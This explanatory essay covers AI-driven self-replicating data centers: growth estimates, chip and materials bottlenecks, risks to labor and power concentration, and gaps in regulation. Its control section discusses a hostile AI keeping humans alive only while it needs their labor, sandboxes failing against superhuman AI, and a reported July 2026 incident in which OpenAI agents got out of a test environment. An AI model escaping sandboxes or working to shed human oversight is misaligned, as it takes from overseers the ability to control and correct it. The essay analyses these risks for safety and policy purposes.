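Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes several ways AI could speed up its own progress. In a software loop, AI recursively improves itself on existing chips. In a chip-technology loop, AI also designs better chips, but a fab needs months to make them. A full industrial loop also produces more chips and the fabs, power plants and robots needed to make them, and each round could initially take years. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, which its models helped design, is an early step toward the chip-technology loop. Self-replicating data centers belong to the industrial loop.

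The industrial loop may be the slowest to start, but it can grow without new ideas, because a second factory can be identical to the first. Software needs new ideas to keep improving, and these may get harder to find. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, discusses why the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger for physical industry than for software.

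Davidson and Rose Hadshar had set out the argument in a 2025 Forethought essay, *The Industrial Explosion*. They expect industrial growth to come in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and factories using today's physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. Finally, machines build things atom by atom and could double in number in days or weeks.

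Altman didn't mention the first stage, but it may help him soonest. AI that schedules tradespeople, checks finished work through cameras and guides inexperienced electricians could speed up construction before OpenAI has any useful robots.

The estimate for the last stage rests partly on how quickly living things reproduce. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such comparisons weak evidence. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, which proves that a physical system can grow that fast, but robots that build data centers would also need a chip factory.

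Epoch AI has also modeled the growth of the whole economy. In its GATE model, investment in compute lets AI do a growing share of tasks, and part of the extra output pays for more compute. Growth can accelerate sharply once AI does nearly everything, because the number of workers no longer limits production. Epoch AI notes that people often use such models to argue that advanced AI could raise world growth above 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, output doubles in about 2.6 years. These models combine all kinds of equipment into a few broad quantities, so researchers can't use them to tell whether an economy would run out of electrical transformers before chips.

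### Binder's estimate from industrial accounts

Binder's calculation is much more detailed. It uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest growth that such an economy could sustain. If industries reinvest everything they produce and all grow at the same rate λ, then

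x − Ax − Dx = λKx

x lists the output of every industry, A gives the inputs they use up, D the equipment they need to replace, and K the equipment and buildings they need for each unit of annual output. The left side is what remains after production and repairs, and the right side is the new capital the industries need to grow. With only one industry, λ reduces to a − d, as in the simpler formula.

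Binder replaced the human workers in these tables with AI and robots. Each robot costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees, since it can work around the clock. With costlier mining and energy, and average delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures, the economy doubles in 1.2 years if factories run as they would in an emergency, or in nine months if they never stop. If a plausible share of output goes to consumption, the doubling times rise to 2.2 years and 1.2 years.

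The price of robots has little effect on the doubling time. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time is still just over two years, assuming factories run the same hours as today and leaving out mining costs and delays. Robots are a small part of the capital in an industrial economy, so the time it takes to reproduce the machine tools, buildings and power plants matters more.

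The US economy wouldn't reach this speed immediately, because it makes too little machinery and metal. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, Binder estimates that utilities, a rough measure of energy supply, would take 4.3 years to double at today's factory hours. Running everything around the clock would shorten this to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays would bring it back to about four. The second doubling would take roughly half as long.

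That model has a single planner directing all investment in the United States while keeping consumption at today's level, which is far more power than OpenAI has. Binder also tried a simpler model in which investors put 0.1 percent of national output into an automated sector each year. In that model, the sector matches the rest of the economy after about twelve years. In the United States, 0.1 percent is around $30 billion, less than the cost of a one-gigawatt data center. A company could afford to start the process, but only if its robots could already do every job in the sector.

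Energy supply is the slowest part of Binder's industrial economy to reproduce. With today's solar panels, the power sector takes about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Binder designs a system of very thin panels meant to last one year instead of 25. With storage and 1,000-kilometer power lines, the system could double in about 16 days. The design relies on plentiful robot labor and on types of solar cell that no company yet makes at scale. Short-lived panels make sense in an economy that doubles every few months, because each panel only has to last long enough to help produce more panels.

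Growth in the power supply would not by itself let data centers grow at the same speed. Binder acknowledges that robots and chips have longer supply chains, could limit growth more tightly, and are harder to analyze from basic physics.

Denain and Rivière instead started from today's factories and parts suppliers. They estimated that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that current supplies of precision gears would allow about 500,000 a year. They also looked at past emergencies, such as the Second World War mobilization, when growth in American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold. If demand for useful humanoids surged at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 million to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 million to 10 million.

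On those figures, the first million humanoids in Altman's essay could exist by about 2030, though most would belong to other companies. Denain and Rivière assumed that human managers and workers would run the factories, and left out robots building robots. Their estimate therefore covers the period before the loop closes, while Binder's mostly covers the period after.

### Work that robots can't do

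All of Binder's estimates assume that AI and robots can do every job in production. An Effective Altruism Forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is. Binder partly accepts this. In his first post, he describes economists' forecasts of slow growth as an implicit prediction that full automation won't happen, and concedes that they may be right about that.

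A better growth model cannot settle this, because the answer depends on whether robots become reliable at long and varied physical jobs and whether software becomes efficient enough. Robots were far from that reliable in the 2025 tests. On software, Binder assumes that one server with eight GPUs can replace more than a hundred workers. He bases this on a rough estimate of the human brain's computing power, which could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way. Binder agrees that if AI needed 1,000 times as much computing, this could strongly limit growth, though he expects the cost to keep falling.

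Robots might also learn most jobs but not all. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. The same closure formula applies here, with c at 95 percent and human labor as the import.

The reply works better for a whole economy than for OpenAI. It assumes that workers can move into the remaining jobs, but a laborer replaced by a digging robot can't quickly become a licensed electrician or learn to install an EUV machine. OpenAI would also have to compete with other companies for people who already have those skills. Even so, a 20-fold increase from one gigawatt a year would take OpenAI more than a third of the way to one gigawatt a week.

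### Chips as the slowest step

A loop can't keep growing faster than its slowest necessary part. One commenter on Binder's first post suggested that this part would be advanced chips, since doubling their production every year with current technology could be hard. Binder replied that semiconductors are a small share of the capital an industrial economy needs, and that industry can make up for long lead times by building more factories at once. He added that he hadn't looked into the issue in detail and the problem might be hidden inside a larger sector of the tables.

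This objection applies much more strongly to Altman's loop than to Binder's economy, because semiconductors make up about half the value of a data center, while a steel mill needs few advanced chips. The tables also average advanced processors with much simpler chips, so they can't show that a single company, ASML, makes the lithography machines. If ASML had to double its output every year from 50 machines, it would need to deliver 800 in the fourth year. Better chip designs and higher yields could reduce the number of machines needed for a given amount of compute, but they would have to keep improving every year.

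Construction time adds to the problem. Tesla's Shanghai car factory took 168 days to build, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for robot factories in China. Similar factories take two years or more in most Western countries, and TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years. Binder points out that the effective delay is only about half the construction time, since builders don't install everything on the first day. Even so, the delay for a fab like TSMC's would be about 21 months, several times what Binder assumes for structures.

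Fab owners could partly make up for this by starting the next plant before finishing the last. If chip production still expands more slowly than power and buildings, it will limit how fast the whole loop grows. A doubling time of two years or more therefore seems more plausible for data centers than the one year Binder calculates for industry in general, at least while data centers depend on today's chipmaking methods.

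### Materials, customers and governments

Raw materials are a weaker objection at the scale Altman describes. If a gigawatt data center contains 30,000 tons of copper, building one a week would require about 1.6 million tons a year, or 7 percent of current mine production. That would probably raise the price of copper, but it wouldn't exhaust the supply.

Copper would be a more serious problem after the whole economy had doubled several times. Binder estimates that the copper content of mined ore would fall from about 0.5 percent today to 0.15 percent in an economy ten times as large, and that each ton of copper would then take more than three times as much mining equipment. Aluminum could replace copper in most electrical uses, though the wires and motors would be bulkier. Oil would run short sooner, at about four times today's economy, so further growth would require a switch to electricity.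 Mining is only about 1 percent of output in Binder's model, so even large increases in its cost do little to slow growth.

Another commenter asked who would buy everything if the economy doubled every month. Others answered that the factories' owners could be the customers, since countries in an arms race, for example, can always use more output. Growth could continue for that reason without being welcome. Binder expects competition to keep reinvestment high even without a war, because a country that consumed half its output would soon fall behind one that reinvested everything.

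Neither answer helps OpenAI much in the early years, when the loop would be least complete and OpenAI would need the most money from customers to pay for imports. It would depend less on that revenue as closure rose, but even at 90 percent closure and $38 billion per gigawatt, building a gigawatt a week would require almost $200 billion of outside goods a year. If compute became so plentiful that its price collapsed, OpenAI might not be able to afford those goods.

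Governments could also slow or stop growth. Binder thinks regulation would mostly move growth elsewhere, because a state or country that banned the robots would see its neighbors get rich. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* summarizes his estimate as roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. Data center developers already look for friendlier places when a town turns them down, which fits Binder's argument.

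Chipmaking is harder to move. The export controls on China show that a few governments can hold back a loop that depends on advanced lithography machines, even if a hundred others would welcome it. Those few governments would lose much of that power if the loop could make the machines itself.

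## Who would control it and what could go wrong

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra guesses that today's AI needs the work of tens of millions of people to keep running. Altman's loop would pass more and more of that work to robots that AI controls and a company owns. Critics worry about what the AI might do once it needs fewer people, and about what the company might do.

### AI that needs fewer workers

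In January 2026 Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits, about a "completely self-sufficient AI population" that could keep copying itself even if every human died. An AI that killed everyone before it could sustain itself would soon lose electricity and repairs. Even a hostile AI therefore has a reason to keep people alive while it depends on their labor, and a complete version of Altman's loop would remove that reason.

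AI's need for human workers would protect people less and less, long before the loop was complete. Nobody could bribe or threaten tens of millions of workers into serving an AI that had turned against them. But once the number fell to thousands or hundreds, Cotra told Asterisk, a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. She also thinks AI might take control while it still relied on people for important physical work. Cutting the number of necessary workers from ten million to ten thousand could matter more for safety than replacing the last ten thousand.

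Workers are also a check on AI's owners. Kalinowski could leave OpenAI over its work for the Pentagon, and an electrician can tell a reporter what is inside a building or refuse to wire it. A robot wouldn't do any of this unless its developer had trained it to.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated Cotra in Asterisk, thinks self-sufficient AI is much further off. He gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He argued that robots may do 99 percent of a job, but someone has to be there for the other 1 percent, whether at a mine in Chile or in a crawl space full of cables. Much of what fab workers know isn't in any textbook, either. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs if those workers all disappeared.

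Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable. That is convincing for chip factories, where a small improvement is worth a lot of money, but less so for their thousands of minor suppliers, many of which would save little by automating their last few workers. Lee's objection makes a fully independent AI less likely in the near future, but it doesn't rule out AI needing far fewer people.

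People can also lose the skills they would need to take the work back. Altman described on Cheeky Pint a "crazy moment" at OpenAI when Codex, its coding agent, went down. Collison joked that everyone had forgotten how to code, and Altman answered, "not all the way". Programmers can get by until the service returns. But if a country stopped training electricians and fab technicians for 20 years, it would need years to train enough people to run its factories again.

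### Who would own the robots

No single company controls the production of data centers today. At PORTS-Pike, SB Energy will own the buildings, and OpenAI will depend on chip designers, TSMC, the memory makers and a utility, any of which can refuse an order or raise its price. That dependence frustrates Altman as a customer, but it also limits what OpenAI or any other company could do alone. If closure rose inside one company, fewer outsiders would be able to refuse it.

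An early lead could also last. If two rivals start with equal numbers of robots and factories and double them every two years, but one starts three years earlier, it will stay 2.8 times as large as long as both keep growing at that rate. If they double every year, it will stay eight times as large. A software company can sometimes close such a gap by copying a rival's idea, but a company that copies a factory's design still has to build the factory.

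Physical production also matters more directly for war. Robots that can assemble turbines and machine tools could probably assemble drones and missiles, and their owner would not need to recruit or train a wartime workforce. In a Forethought podcast, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discussed whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined, and why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in the industrial race and could win it even after losing the race to build advanced AI. One likely reason is that such governments can override local objections to mines, power lines and factories.

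Rose Hadshar, also of Forethought, thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. In an interview, she said that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds. A small group with a vast AI workforce might get around them. Courts and legislatures would still exist, but a company might double its factories in the two years a court might take to hear a case.

In August 2026 Altman shared the general worry about a few powerful players controlling AI, according to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promised to resist a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence, and contrasted it with one in which power is decentralized among people. He also defended OpenAI's habit of "vertically integrating to lower costs", which means doing more of its suppliers' work itself.

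These two commitments are in tension. Cheap compute would spread AI's benefits by letting many more people use it. A student or a small clinic could afford help that only large companies can buy now. But they would still depend on the data centers' owner, who could change the price or cut off the service. Spreading power as well would require many owners, which could happen if OpenAI sold its robots to competing builders instead of keeping them.

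In a 2025 essay, Altman proposed solving alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as people intend, and then making superintelligence cheap and not too concentrated. In response, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*) asked why, given history, anyone should expect the owners of superintelligence to give up power voluntarily. He thought a very rich elite might well treat everyone else generously, but that nothing would force them to.

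OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents competition as one way to help prevent a concentration of power. Competition would help if several companies built loops of similar size at about the same time, but it would also push each company to reinvest as much as possible and to remove people from any step where they slowed things down.

### Cheap compute and time for safety work

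In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected the next day in Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, writing, "Making compute cheaper speeds things up without any necessary increase in understanding."

Lovely used Altman's own reasoning from a year earlier. In February 2023, Altman wrote that a slower move from human-level AI to superintelligence would give people "more time to figure out empirically how to solve the safety problem". He also argued for building advanced AI early, while compute was scarce, because if developers waited until it was abundant, they could use a large stock of chips to improve the first human-level system very quickly. Researchers call that stock a compute overhang, and a plan to make chips plentiful would enlarge it.

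Lovely's objection applies somewhat differently to self-replicating data centers, because robots that can run a fab already require very capable AI, whereas the 2024 plan would have produced chips before anyone had human-level AI. The loop would therefore add compute during the transition Altman wanted to slow down. But it might arrive too late to affect the most dangerous period. Davidson and Hadshar expect rapid industrial growth to start later than AI's improvement of its own software, and to proceed more slowly. If they are right, people will have succeeded or failed at controlling the first superhuman systems before robots have built many data centers.

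More compute could also help safety researchers, who need it to test and monitor models, but only if they get a share of it. OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to research on controlling the most dangerous kind of AI. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported that, according to his sources, the company never delivered it. Twice as much compute would make such a promise easier to keep, but it would also give the researchers more and larger models to check. Some of their work, such as deciding whether an experiment shows that a model is safe, may depend more on careful human thought than on compute.

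### What Altman would and wouldn't hand over

According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Altman told Collison he would prefer "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" to one vastly more intelligent system. He argued that society is robust because many people keep one another in check. He used to worry that AI was heading toward one centralized mind, but he now finds teams of agents that check and compete with each other more promising.

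A trillion agents would need far more hardware than exists. Epoch AI estimates 33 million to 171 million top-end agents, based on memory shipped through 2027. Reaching a trillion would take a roughly 6,000- to 30,000-fold increase, or 13 to 15 doublings, though more efficient software could supply many of those doublings. So Altman's case against a single superintelligence is also a reason to want something like his loop.

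Even a trillion agents might not act independently. If they were copies of one model, they could share the same flaw, and a company that owned all their data centers could give them all the same instructions. Human society is robust because people have different interests, own property and can refuse to cooperate. Altman's argument would be stronger if the agents came from different developers and ran on hardware with different owners.

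Constantin reported that Altman said sandboxes, isolated environments in which developers test AI, work only "to a point" against AI far smarter than people. In July 2026 OpenAI agents got out of a test environment, which Altman described as the company's biggest single wake-up call, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). By Parekh's account, Altman thinks that monitoring a model's behavior and internal activity works for longer than a sandbox, but that developers eventually need real confidence that the model wants people to stay in control.

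A sandbox would be little use for AI that runs a factory, because its job is to act on the outside world. The owner could still limit what each robot can reach and how much force it can use. But an AI that orders parts, schedules deliveries and directs thousands of machines needs wide access to do its work, so safety would depend mostly on Altman's later safeguards.

On the a16z podcast in December 2026, Altman said his confidence in safely handing research over to self-improving AI "is not super high". According to 茄子, he called himself an accelerationist by nature and said he regretted having to argue for a limit on AI's intelligence. EconoTimes reported that in November he had called giving AI control a "terrible idea" and warned that it could happen by accident or design (*Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*, 2026).

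Altman's proposed limit on AI capability would do little to restrain self-replicating data centers. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan that would require AI companies to show they have enough safeguards before passing each level of capability. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity limit would restrict how intelligent a model is, but not how many copies run or how many factories they operate. A company could stay below the limit while doubling its robots and data centers every year.

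The plan also doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI wants shared rules partly because a company that is cautious alone can fall behind its competitors. It said a pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has argued that AI companies can't deal with the risks by themselves, Outlook Business reported.

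Altman and Pachocki have also written that "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want" and that it would be dangerous, according to The Executive Brief's *Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki warn*. Taken literally, this rules out a data center that reproduces itself with no human involvement. Altman may intend that people still decide what the robots build, which would fit both statements. He would then need to explain which decisions people would still make and how they would keep up with a system whose main attraction is its speed.

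### The skilled trades

Electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers are among the clearest beneficiaries of the data center boom, and OpenAI has partnered with their unions to train more of them. If Altman's plan worked, robots would eventually do these workers' jobs.

An electrical apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so someone who begins in 2027 will qualify in 2031 or 2032 and may hope to work until the 2070s. Robots could spoil that plan even if they don't arrive soon. OpenAI is asking young people to commit to a 40-year career while developing machines meant to take over much of the work.

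For a while, growth could create more jobs than robots removed. At Abilene's rate of about 8,000 worker-years per gigawatt, building one gigawatt a year without robots would employ 8,000 people. If OpenAI built 52 gigawatts a year and robots did 95 percent of the work, it would employ about 21,000. If robots did 99 percent, it would employ about 4,200. Total employment could rise for years and then drop quickly, with little warning in the job figures.

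Skilled workers might lose their advantage over novices before they lose their jobs. Cotra described people wearing head cameras and earpieces, following instructions from an AI that had all the expertise. An AI that could guide a novice through wiring a panel would make an experienced electrician's skills less valuable, though licensing laws would slow the change. The novice would get a better-paid job, at least until a robot could follow the same instructions.

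History gives some reason for optimism. IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world* notes that people feared mass unemployment from machines during earlier slumps, including the Great Depression, and that the fears proved false when full employment returned. Those machines replaced particular kinds of work, and people moved to other kinds. Mowshowitz objects that sufficiently advanced AI would do the new jobs too. Even if he is wrong, a 50-year-old pipefitter in southern Ohio can't easily move into whatever occupation grows next.

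According to 茄子, Altman said on a16z that the AI industry had in effect offered the public material wealth in exchange for freedom and a say in the future, which sounded like an invitation to become a happy pet. He called this the wrong direction for AI as well as poor communication. Lower prices would help displaced workers but would not replace their wages or the bargaining power that comes with a skill employers need.

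### What people could still control

Regulators have more chances to find and stop a factory or power plant than a piece of software. Someone can copy a model to another country in minutes, but a gigawatt site takes years to build, and Epoch AI can follow its progress from satellite images. The site needs land, heavy equipment and usually a power connection. Local opponents have already stopped or delayed dozens of data centers. An illegal factory would also be hard to move after an inspector found it.

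Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would probably delay adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once the technology was ready. She noted that the industry isn't heavily regulated and is eager to automate itself. Her estimate seems right for chip design and perhaps for the inside of a fab, but too short for power lines, which can already take more than a decade to complete.

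Some controls would also weaken as the loop grew. A utility can cut power to a data center that depends on the grid, but not to one that runs on its own solar farm and batteries. Refusing permits for new buildings would leave the existing ones running. Governments that want the investment may compete to approve sites, much as Texas school districts are considering tax breaks for Musk's chip factory.

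A government could have stronger control by withholding imported parts. The closer the loop came to full closure, the more construction each withheld dollar of parts could stop. But the owner could also stockpile parts more cheaply. At one gigawatt a week, raising closure from 90 to 99 percent would cut the cost of a year's supply from almost $200 billion to about $20 billion. A government that relied on this control would have to watch stockpiles as well as shipments.

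People could keep authority by leaving the self-replication loop incomplete. They could require human approval for each new site, have a separate organization make one essential component, or limit how many robots one operator may run. Cotra's proposed count of the people AI still needs would show whether such measures were working. These measures would all slow expansion somewhat, so if only one company adopted them, it would risk falling behind.

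### The rules that already apply

American workplace law would be the first to apply to the robots. Employers must protect their workers from recognized serious hazards, and federal regulations cover machine guards and shutting off power before maintenance. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has relied on these general rules instead of a standard written for robots. The rules are an imperfect fit for humanoids, because cutting the power, the usual emergency response, can make a balancing robot fall on someone. The law protects employees, so it would apply less to a site as people left.

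The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires outside assessment of certain safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behavior. It also covers machines that a company builds for its own use, as OpenAI might. Assessors check whether the machine could injure someone, but they don't check whether it could help build too many others.

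Site permits have a similar limit. A county can reject a data center because of noise or water use, and an air regulator can restrict its turbines. Neither has to consider whether the data center's computers will direct the construction of ten more in other states. Each project could meet every local requirement while the whole system grew faster than anyone had agreed to.

AI laws deal more directly with loss of control, but they regulate models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. It mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so a model that only ran OpenAI's robots in Texas might fall outside it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades their control. They must also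 report to the state on risks from models they use internally, but the law doesn't require them to get permission before connecting a model to a factory.

Competition law also has a gap. American regulators can try to block a company from buying a rival, and they can sue one that excludes competitors unfairly. But size alone is not illegal, and a self-replicating system would grow by building more data centers rather than by acquiring rivals.

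None of these rules limits how much of its own supply chain an AI may run, or requires a country to keep enough people who could run it instead. They also don't give any official the power to stop the whole system from expanding. A government that wanted to stop the expansion today would have to do it through individual permits, export licenses and lawsuits.
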